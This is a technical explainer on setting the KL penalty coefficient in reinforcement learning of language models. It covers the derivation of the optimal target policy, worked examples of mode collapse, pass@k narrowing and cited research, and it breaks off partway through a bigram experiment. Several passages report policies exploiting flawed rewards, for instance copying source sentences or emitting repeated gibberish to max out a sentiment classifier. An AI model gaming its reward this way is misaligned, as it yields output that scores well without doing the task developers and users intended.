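# Choosing the KL penalty coefficient to prevent policy collapse in reinforcement learning of language models

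## The KL penalty, its coefficient and the meaning of collapse

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It answers a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. Developers first train the model to imitate a large body of writing. Many then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, some procedure gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x.

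Reinforcement learning tends to narrow what a language model writes if it continues long enough. To limit this, developers often keep a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of reinforcement learning, as a reference policy. They subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the trained policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference. The coefficient beta sets the weight of this penalty. If beta is too small, the policy can concentrate its probability on a few outputs, and if beta is too large, the policy barely improves on the reference.

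### Rewards and the objective

Rewards for text come from two main sources. A learned reward is the score of a model trained on preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, then trained a reward model to predict their choices. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the output. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines this reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise; for code, the check is a set of unit tests. The difference matters because a learned reward can be wrong about an output, sometimes badly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "at best a proxy objective". Checkers also have gaps, since a wrong derivation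 can reach the right number, but they have fewer.

With either kind of reward, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and E is the average over training prompts and over answers sampled from π. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y again sampled from π.

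With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. If every answer a policy gives is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as it was under the reference, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is one nat.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2; after some training the policy gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. Then

KL = 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38 nats.

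Suppose B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0. The expected reward has then risen from 0.2 to 0.6. At beta = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04, so J is 0.56, well above the reference policy's 0.2. At beta = 2 the penalty is 0.76 and J is −0.16, which is below the reference policy's value. The two policies have the same J when beta is about 1.05.

KL is not symmetric, and its direction matters a good deal for collapse. The average above runs over the policy's own samples, so it is a reverse KL, as Lambert calls it in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two correct answers and the policy stops producing one of them, the reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the average ran over the reference's samples instead, the KL would be infinite. The penalty therefore strongly discourages text that the reference almost never produces, but only fairly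 weakly discourages the policy from dropping text that the reference produces often.

### PPO and GRPO

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017). In each round of PPO, the current policy generates a batch of outputs, and a snapshot of it serves as the "old" policy. A second network, the value function, estimates the reward to expect at each point in the text. A token's advantage is roughly how much better things went than that estimate. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, and clipping limits how far. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction its advantage favours, further movement adds nothing to the objective. *Clipping-Free Policy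 Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an approximation to a trust region, which is a limit on the size of a single update. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. They measured 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with no restraint.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each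 wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas Ziegler and colleagues, who trained with PPO, subtracted it from the reward.

It is easy to take clipping for a substitute for the KL penalty, since both hold the policy back. Clipping compares the policy with a version of itself from moments earlier. The KL penalty compares it with the reference, which does not move during the run. A token whose probability grows by 20% in each of twenty rounds never leaves the clipping band, yet it ends up 38 times as probable as it was at the start. Clipping limits the speed of travel and the KL penalty limits the distance. (There is a trap in the notation. Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty with a coefficient β, but theirs measured distance from the old policy, so their values say nothing about the beta discussed here.)

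### Three failures with one name

Researchers use "collapse" for at least three different failures, and a beta that prevents one of them may do little about another.

One meaning of collapse is the loss of acceptable modes. A mode is a group of similar outputs, such as one answer or one way of solving a problem, that holds a distinct share of the probability. A model that used to prove a geometry theorem by coordinates, similar triangles or trigonometry, and now uses only coordinates, has lost two modes, even though its proofs are still correct.

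In reward exploitation, by contrast, the policy concentrates on outputs that score well because the reward is mistaken. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 human labels are a mild case. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers nevertheless preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers saw a mismatch between the quality they had wanted and what labellers checked, but they also offered a more favourable explanation, that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The text was fluent, the copied passages varied from article to article, and the KL penalty was active throughout.

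Another failure is degenerate text. In a different experiment, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and removed the penalty. In the samples they printed, the policy answered every prompt with the same string, beginning "!! These These These sound flowed instantly". Its mean score was about +8.0, which for the classifier means 99.97% positive. All three failures occur in this run, which is perhaps why "collapse" came to refer to all of them. A variant with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomness, partly separates them, since its outputs differed from one another but were still gibberish.

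The KL penalty discourages some of these failures much more than others. Ziegler's continuations were 24 tokens long. If the reference gives each token of a nonsense string a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that always writes that string has a KL divergence of 24 · ln 1000 ≈ 166 nats from the reference. Making a habit universal when the reference already shows it in one output out of ten adds only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, and dropping one of two equally likely answers adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A modest beta can therefore rule out gibberish while barely discouraging the loss of modes. That loss best fits the word "collapse" when it is used without a qualifier, and it is the hardest of the three failures to notice because the average reward can keep rising while it happens.

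### Measuring collapse

Entropy is the most direct measure of spread. It is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own outputs, so it is 0 if the policy always gives the same answer and 0.69 nats if it splits evenly between two. Summing over every possible long answer is infeasible, so practitioners usually track the average entropy of the next-token distribution. This is easy to compute but can mislead, because high entropy doesn't always reflect useful variety. The gibberish under the entropy bonus was varied, and a model can word a single method in a hundred ways. Counting distinct final answers or strategies in a sample of outputs measures useful variety more closely, but somebody has to decide when two solutions count as the same.

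With verifiable rewards, pass@k avoids that judgement. It is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves, so pass@1 is average accuracy. A model that has lost modes can score higher on pass@1 but lower on pass@k for larger k.

In a set of ten problems, method A solves eight and method B solves the other two. The reference policy cannot distinguish the two kinds of problem, so it uses A in 90% of attempts at any problem and B in 10%. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 74%. Method A earns more reward on average, so training shifts probability towards it until the policy uses only A.

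| Attempts (k) | Reference: A 90%, B 10% | After training: A only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 80% |
| 2 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 93% | 80% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 80% |

The trained policy does better than the reference with one attempt per problem but worse with two or more, and it never solves the two problems that need B, however many attempts it gets. If training leaves the relative probabilities of outputs within method A unchanged, the KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats. At beta = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.01 against a gain in reward of 0.06. Once the penalty is included, the collapsed policy scores worse than the reference only if beta is above about 0.57. A policy that learned to pick the right method for each problem would beat both, but that is harder to learn than a blanket preference for A.

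Real models show the same crossing. Yue and colleagues compared models trained on verifiable rewards with their base models, mostly on mathematics and code. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier reported a weaker version of this finding, that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but did not improve pass@k. None of these comparisons varied beta, so they establish the narrowing but don't show how much of it a larger beta would have prevented.

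A model may score well on pass@k by luck, since with enough attempts it can stumble on the right number. Yue and colleagues checked for this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by reading each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it still solved occasionally. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. This small check suggests that the scores aren't mainly luck, and unit tests for code are also hard to pass by guessing. However, pass@k can miss a loss of variety because it requires only one working method per problem. A model that has gone from five good proofs of a theorem to one scores exactly as before.

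### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 melodies, froze a copy as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL, which is the J above divided by c, so their c is beta. They wanted the penalty partly because it contains an entropy term, which encourages diversity. A comparison model trained on the music rules alone drifted until the frozen copy assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the model could exploit the reward by writing "N" repeatedly or an endless chain of carbon atoms, so they added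 penalties to the reward to prevent this.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and in some runs adjusted beta during training to hold the KL near a target. They gave three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it keeps the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style. These purposes correspond closely to the three failures above, and one coefficient has to serve all of them. According to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models have since dropped the penalty, which is equivalent to setting beta = 0.

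Whoever sets beta decides, knowingly or not, how much extra reward justifies one more nat of distance from the reference. Its value means little unless one knows the size of the rewards. Jaques and colleagues used c = 0.5 for their melodies. At that rate, ignoring their discount on later rewards, the 3 points for a melody with a single highest or lowest note were equivalent to 6 nats, and the 100 points deducted for excessive repetition to 200. In the version of their method that used the full KL objective, repeated notes fell from 63.3% to 0.02%, but the share of melodies with a single highest note also fell, from 64.7% to 59.4%. They attributed the poor result on the highest note to its small reward.

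## Theory: the policy that a given beta asks for

For any prompt, the reference probabilities, the rewards and beta determine exactly one policy with the highest J, which can be written down without training anything. This target policy is what perfect training would produce in a model that could represent any distribution. If the target policy has lost most of the good answers, a better optimiser won't restore them.

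### Deriving the target policy

Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. Both parts of J are averages over the policy's own outputs, so they fit under one average:

J(π) = E[r(y) − beta · log π(y) + beta · log π_ref(y)]

Take −beta outside the average, and write r(y)/beta as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/beta):

J(π) = −beta · E[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/beta))]

This is nearly a KL divergence. The one defect is that the products π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each product by Z, the sum of them all, cures that and defines the target policy:

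π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = beta · log Z − beta · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference, the rewards and beta, but not on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the target. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only maximiser. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) gives this proof. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gets the same policy by calculus, setting the derivative of J with respect to each probability to zero while holding their sum at 1. Fan's conditions are that beta is positive, the rewards have an upper bound, and the policy only uses outputs to which the reference gives some probability.

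KL(π ‖ π*) measures how far the policy is from the target, whereas the penalty measures how far it is from the reference. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity above holds for every policy, so it also covers a network that cannot represent π* exactly. The best policy such a network can represent is the one closest to π* in reverse KL, which may not be very close.

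Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/beta) is the evidence, and the target policy is the posterior. They thought this explained why the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. It does so only if beta is large enough for the prior to keep some influence over the posterior. They conceded that their account offered limited guidance on choosing settings such as beta.

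### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. A is bad and has a reward of 0. B, C and D are acceptable, with rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The reference policy gives A a probability of 50% and D a probability of 5%. For beta = 0.1, multiplying the four reference probabilities by e⁰, e⁸, e⁹ and e¹⁰ gives weights of 0.5, 894, 1,215 and 1,101. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3,212, gives the target policy. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

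| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (0.8) | C (0.9) | D (1.0) | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.425 | 0 |
| Target, beta = 1 | 29.9% | 39.9% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 0.599 | 0.08 |
| Target, beta = 0.1 | 0.02% | 27.8% | 37.8% | 34.3% | 0.906 | 0.99 |
| Target, beta = 0.05 | under 0.01% | 7.2% | 26.8% | 66.0% | 0.959 | 1.75 |
| Target, beta = 0.01 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 1.000 | 2.99 |

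At beta = 1, even a perfectly trained policy gives the bad answer about 30% of the time. At beta = 0.1, the bad answer almost disappears and the three acceptable ones have similar shares, which is close to ideal here. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average reward by only 0.09 and leaves D as the only answer. If the reward is learned, the gap of 0.1 between C and D could easily be error in the reward model, and the policy would then have collapsed onto an answer that isn't better than the ones it lost.

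As beta decreases, the target policy's entropy can rise before it falls. The reference has an entropy of 1.14 nats, and the targets at beta = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 have entropies of 1.26, 1.09 and 0.001 nats. With a moderate penalty, the target can spread probability more evenly than the reference does, because it moves probability from a common bad answer to rarer good ones.

Dymetman proves that the policy in each row has the lowest KL from the reference of any policy with the same average reward, and that beta is the reward gained per extra nat of KL at that point. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.05, for example, raises the average reward by 0.052 and the KL by 0.77 nats. The gain is about 0.07 per nat, which lies between the two betas.

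### The odds between two outputs

Dividing π*(y₁) by π*(y₂) removes Z. In logarithms,

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / beta

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their analysis on this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. As beta shrinks, the reference term stays fixed and the reward term grows. For example, D is six times less likely than B under the reference, which contributes −1.79 to the log-odds, and its reward is 0.2 higher. At beta = 1 the log-odds of D over B are −1.59, so B is about five times as likely. At beta = 0.1 they are +0.21, and D is slightly ahead. At beta = 0.01 they are +18.2, and D is about 81 million times as likely.

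A linear difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give the case of two outputs that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. At beta = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the better output is e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) times as likely. A beta this small also removes most of the protection against gibberish. In the earlier example, a nonsense string put the policy 166 nats from its reference. The penalty for that string is 16.6 at beta = 0.1 but only 0.17 at beta = 0.001. At the smaller beta, the string is worth producing if the learned reward overrates it by more than 0.17.

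The same formula says when two outputs change places. Setting the log odds to zero gives

beta = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two good modes. The first has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of −4.05, and the second has a reward of 1.0 and a reference log probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the policy should switch from preferring the first mode to preferring the second when beta falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their simulation, the trained policy switched between beta = 0.15 and beta = 0.10. In the four-answer example, B overtakes A when beta falls below 1.57, C overtakes B below 0.144, and D overtakes C below 0.091.

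The two modes are equally likely at the switch, but as beta falls further, the policy soon collapses onto the higher-reward mode. In the two-mode problem, the odds in favor of that mode are 22 to 1 at beta = 0.05 and about ten billion to 1 at beta = 0.01. Keeping a substantial probability on both modes therefore requires a beta within a fairly narrow range. That range depends on the reward gap and the reference odds, which differ from prompt to prompt.

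A mode usually contains many outputs with different rewards. Its weight in the target policy is its reference probability times the average of exp(r/beta) over its outputs, taken under the reference. When beta is small, the best-scoring outputs dominate that average. Suppose two modes are equally likely under the reference. Every output in the first scores 0.9. In the second, 1% of outputs score 1.0 and the rest score 0.5. At beta = 0.1, the first mode is about 22 times as likely as the second. At beta = 0.01, the second is about 220 times as likely as the first, and nearly all of its probability lies on the outputs that score 1.0.

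Where two outputs have the same reward, the last term of the formula vanishes and they keep the reference's odds at every beta. This is the usual situation with verifiable rewards. If a model writes a correct proof by coordinates nine times as often as a correct proof by trigonometry, the target policy does too, whether beta is 10 or 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues stress the practical consequence, which is that lowering beta never helps a rare correct answer catch up with a common one. (Their remedy, MARA, changes the rewards instead of beta.)

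They also derive the target when an entropy bonus with coefficient η accompanies the penalty. The log odds become

(beta · log reference ratio + reward difference) / (beta + η)

An entropy bonus with the same coefficient as the KL penalty thus halves both terms, weakening the influence of the reference as well as the effect of the reward. With no KL penalty, the target is proportional to exp(r(y)/η), so a nonsense string is as likely as a sensible one with the same reward. This fits the result of Ziegler and colleagues, who got varied gibberish when they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus.

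### Only the ratio of reward to beta matters

The target policy depends on the rewards only through r(y)/beta, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on it as dividing beta by 10. With rewards of 0, 8, 9 and 10 and beta = 1, the four answers get the same probabilities as in the table's row for beta = 0.1. A published beta therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, exp(constant/beta). The constant can differ between prompts, since each prompt has its own Z. Rewards therefore affect the policy only through differences between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if a reward model scores all answers to one prompt around −3 and all answers to another around +5.

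The effective beta is the coefficient that would give the same balance between reward and KL penalty on the raw reward scale. If a developer doubles all the rewards and leaves beta at 0.1, the effective beta is 0.05, and in the example D goes from 34% to 66%. Any step that rescales rewards changes the effective beta, even if the beta setting stays the same.

Multiplying the rewards by 10 at a fixed beta gives the same target policy as dividing beta by 10 at the original rewards, but training speed can differ. The objective is ten times as large in the first case, so the optimiser will take larger steps unless it corrects for the scale.

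### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a verifiable reward the target policy needs only two numbers, beta and the reference's success rate p. Every correct output gets the factor exp(1/beta) and every incorrect one gets 1. Dymetman gives the resulting success rate as

s = p · exp(1/beta) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/beta))

In other words, the odds of success are exp(1/beta) times what they were. Solving for beta gives the coefficient that a chosen success rate requires:

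beta = 1 / [log(s/(1 − s)) + log((1 − p)/p)]

The KL from the reference depends on the same two rates:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

Dymetman calculates the beta needed to reach a 90% success rate from several starting points. A model that starts at 10% needs a beta of 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs 0.45. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time needs an infinite beta, which means no training. The table adds two harder cases and lists the KL in each.

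| Success rate of the reference | Beta for a 90% target | KL at 90% (nats) | Least KL at 100% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.110 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 1% | 0.147 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Dymetman concludes that a target success rate is a more meaningful setting than beta, because it specifies the result the developer wants regardless of how good the model was to begin with. That is fair, but the formula applies to one prompt, and a training set has many. At beta = 0.228, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets a target of 90%, one with 50% gets 98.8%, and one with 1% gets 45%. Putting the average success rate into the formula can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the average target. If half the prompts start at 19% and half at 1%, the average success rate is 10%, for which the formula gives 90%, but the actual targets are 95% and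 45%, which average 70%.

These numbers are also surprisingly large compared with the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues call common. At beta = 0.1, the target policy's odds of success are already 22,000 times the reference's, so a prompt that the reference solves 1% of the time has a target success rate of 99.6%. A smaller beta can add at most 0.4 percentage points to that. It changes the target much only on prompts that the reference almost never solves, and the policy can learn little from those. At a success rate of one in 22,000, a batch of 16 attempts contains a correct answer about once in 1,400 batches.

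In theory, a very small beta brings little benefit and no loss of diversity when rewards are strictly binary. Diversity suffers once correct answers earn different rewards. For example, if a length penalty separates the rewards of two correct answers by 0.05, then at beta = 0.001 the shorter answer's probability relative to the longer one's grows by a factor of e⁵⁰.

With binary rewards, the target policy raises the probability of every correct output to a prompt by the same factor. This raises the success rate on each prompt, and therefore pass@k for every k. So when a trained model has lower pass@k than its base model at large k, as Yue and colleagues found, the target policy for a binary reward cannot be the cause. Either the run had no KL penalty, the reward wasn't binary, or training ended at a policy other than the target.

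### The filtered reference

As beta approaches zero, the probability of incorrect outputs also approaches zero, while the correct outputs keep their relative odds. The limit is the filtered reference, which is the reference policy conditioned on the output being correct. One could sample from it without training by drawing outputs from the reference policy and discarding the incorrect ones.

Dymetman shows that it is the fully correct policy closest to the reference. For a correct output, the filtered probability f(y) is π_ref(y)/p, so π_ref(y) = p · f(y). If a policy π produces only correct outputs, then

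KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log f(y)] − log p = −log p + KL(π ‖ f)

The first part, −log p, is the minimum KL divergence for any policy that is always correct. The second part is the additional divergence from favouring some correct outputs over others.

Suppose a checker in the four-answer example gives B, C and D a reward of 1 each. The reference policy's success rate is then 50%, and the filtered reference has B at 60%, C at 30% and D at 10%. The filtered reference has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always answers B has a KL of 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20 nats, and one that always answers D has a KL of 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.00 nats. All three policies get a reward of 1, so their J values differ only because of the penalty, and the difference is very small when beta is small. At beta = 0.001, J is only about 0.0005 lower for always answering B than for the filtered reference.

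The target policy under the binary reward keeps all three answers however small beta gets, even though that reward carries less information than the graded one. Under the graded reward, only D remains as beta approaches zero. At beta = 0.1, however, the graded reward spreads probability more evenly, giving the three answers similar shares, while the binary reward keeps the reference's 6:3:1 ratio.

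Researchers disagree about whether the filtered reference counts as collapsed. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, so for them a reference that strongly favours one correct answer leads to a collapsed target. The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) presents loss of diversity as the natural result of optimising the objective correctly. Dymetman treats the same distribution as the ideal, since it retains as much of the base model as full correctness allows. The two sides agree on the mathematics but judge the target by different standards. If collapse means losing modes that the reference had, the filtered reference hasn't collapsed. The proof by trigonometry that was rare before training becomes more likely, and its probability relative to the proof by coordinates doesn't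 change. The case against graded rewards at a small beta is much stronger, because there the target policy does drop acceptable answers.

### Beta near zero and beta at zero

Setting beta to 0 differs from making it very small. For any positive beta there is one best policy. As beta falls towards 0, that policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs the reference can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. In the limit, it divides the probability among those outputs in the same proportions as the reference. With binary rewards, this limit is the filtered reference.

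At beta = 0 the reference disappears from the objective, and J is just the average reward. If a single output scores highest, the best policy always produces it, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They point out that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this. If several outputs tie for the highest score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good. In the checker example, J = 1 for the filtered reference, for a policy that always answers B, and for a policy that always answers D. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point and the training algorithm.

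Dymetman attributes the apparent contradiction to the order of two steps, comparing the policies and lowering beta to 0. The filtered reference scores higher than any other fully correct policy by beta times a number of nats that doesn't depend on beta. This gap shrinks to zero as beta does, but it is positive for any beta above 0. The filtered reference therefore ranks first if the policies are compared before beta is lowered, but they tie if beta is set to 0 first.

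The difference between letting beta approach zero and setting it to zero matters less with a learned reward, because exact ties are rare and both lead to a single output. It matters a good deal with verifiable rewards, where many recipes drop the penalty and so remove the only term that distinguishes a varied set of correct answers from one correct answer repeated.

### Does any positive beta rule out collapse?

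An exponential is never zero, so the target policy gives some probability to every output that the reference can produce. Some researchers have taken this as proof that the KL penalty prevents collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to write subtly wrong reasoning steps while a reward model learns to catch them. They prove in an appendix that the generator's target policy has full support, meaning that it gives every output a nonzero probability. They then conclude, in a corollary titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

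The theorem is correct, but it is a poor guide to the diversity a user would observe. In the four-answer example, the target policy at beta = 0.01 has full support, yet a user would almost always see D. Seeing C would take about 7,300 samples on average, seeing B about 81 million, and seeing A more than 10⁴².

The settings Juneja and colleagues used show the same gap between support and diversity. Their penalty coefficient is 0.01, and the generator gets a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts and 0 for one it catches. If two wrong steps are equally likely under the reference, and one is accepted 60% of the time and the other 50%, their average rewards differ by 0.1. With the penalty alone, the optimal policy favors the first step by odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to 1. The training objective also includes an entropy bonus of 0.01, which reduces the odds to e⁵, or about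 150, to 1. Even with the bonus, the odds are e⁵⁰ to 1 in favor of a step that is always accepted over one that never is. Juneja and colleagues note that the policy concentrates near the best-scoring outputs as the coefficient approaches 0.

Full support also doesn't distinguish a collapsed model from a healthy one. Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so even a model trained with no penalty has full support. The policy that answered every prompt with the same nonsense in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments had full support too.

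A more useful guarantee puts a number on the probability that remains. Z cannot exceed exp(r_max/beta), where r_max is the highest reward, and therefore

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y) · exp(−(r_max − r(y))/beta)

An output that scores d below the best keeps at least a fraction exp(−d/beta) of its reference probability. For that fraction to be a tenth or more, beta must be at least d/2.3. In the four-answer example, beta must be at least 0.043 for C and 0.087 for B.

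## Theory and small exact experiments: what training reaches instead

With a reward of 0 or 1, the target policy keeps every correct answer in the reference's proportions, however small beta is, yet trained models often lose some of these answers. This could be due to a model-class gap, where the network cannot represent the target, or an optimisation gap, where it can but gradient ascent does not reach it. Dymetman separates the two and regards the model-class gap as more fundamental, though his own small experiment suggests that the optimisation gap does at least as much damage.

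### Accuracy against nearness

Take two policies, π and π′, with success rates s and s′. The difference between their objectives is

J(π′) − J(π) = (s′ − s) − beta · [KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

Lowering beta shrinks the KL penalty but leaves the success term unchanged. A more accurate policy that lies further from the reference therefore scores higher on the objective exactly when beta is smaller than the gain in success divided by the additional KL divergence in nats.

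Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs. The reference assigns probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18% to the three correct outputs and 25% to each of the two incorrect ones. The table shows J for four policies he compares.

| Policy | Success rate | KL from reference (nats) | J at beta = 0.1 | J at beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered reference | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Close to the filtered reference, with 7% errors | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
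| 88% on one correct output | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Always the same correct output | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The diverse policy with a few errors scores higher than both concentrated policies at beta = 0.1, but lower than both at beta = 0.01. It scores lower than the policy that always repeats one output once beta drops below 0.07/1.86, or about 0.038.

The filtered reference still ranks first in both columns, so the argument for collapse must also assume that the network can represent the concentrated policies but not the filtered reference. Dymetman bases this assumption on observations rather than algebra. Autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, can easily memorise a single output by giving one particular token a high probability at each position. Matching the filtered reference is much harder because, at every point in an answer, the model would have to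 reweight each possible next token by the chance that the reference, continuing from that token, would finish correctly. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checkers, no standard autoregressive model can do this.

He calls the resulting prediction of collapse "not a formal guarantee", which seems right because the algebra shows that accuracy dominates at small beta, but not that the most accurate policies available to a large network are the concentrated ones.

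### The bigram experiment

To test the argument, Dymetman built a problem small enough to calculate exactly. Each output is three tokens long and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference has randomly chosen, mildly uneven token probabilities and succeeds about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It has no access to the first token when it generates the third, so it cannot represent the filtered reference.

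For each beta, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on J, using exact gradients instead of samples.

| Beta | 1/beta | Entropy (nats) | Where the probability lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.52 | (0,0,0) 37%, the rest over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.10 | (0,0,0) 63%, (1,1,1) 20%, (2,2,2) 14% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.22 | (0,0,0) 97% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.06 | (0,0,0) 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.04 | (0,0,0) 99.6% |

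Over the whole range, entropy falls from about 3.1 nats, near the reference, to 0.04 nats, while the success rate rises to nearly 1. The filtered reference has an entropy of about 2.0 nats.

Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random references, with success rates from 0.25 to 0.42. At beta = 0.02, the average success rate was 0.996 and the average entropy was 0.23. The entropies varied by 0.27 around that average, which suggests that some runs kept more than one sequence.

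He also fitted bigram policies directly to the filtered reference, and these came much closer to it than the trained policies did. He takes this to show that the objective doesn't make full use of the bigram class. But the policy with the lowest forward KL (the KL averaged over the filtered reference's outputs) has a success rate of only 0.39, hardly an improvement on 0.35, and few developers would choose it.

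### How much of the collapse comes from the model class?

The bigram problem is small enough to separate the two gaps by hand. Suppose a middle token of 2 could follow either a 0 or a 1. The model could not then match the last token to the first, and it would sometimes be wrong. In a fully correct bigram policy, each middle token must therefore appear with only one pair of first and last tokens. That allows at most three sequences, so the entropy is at most ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

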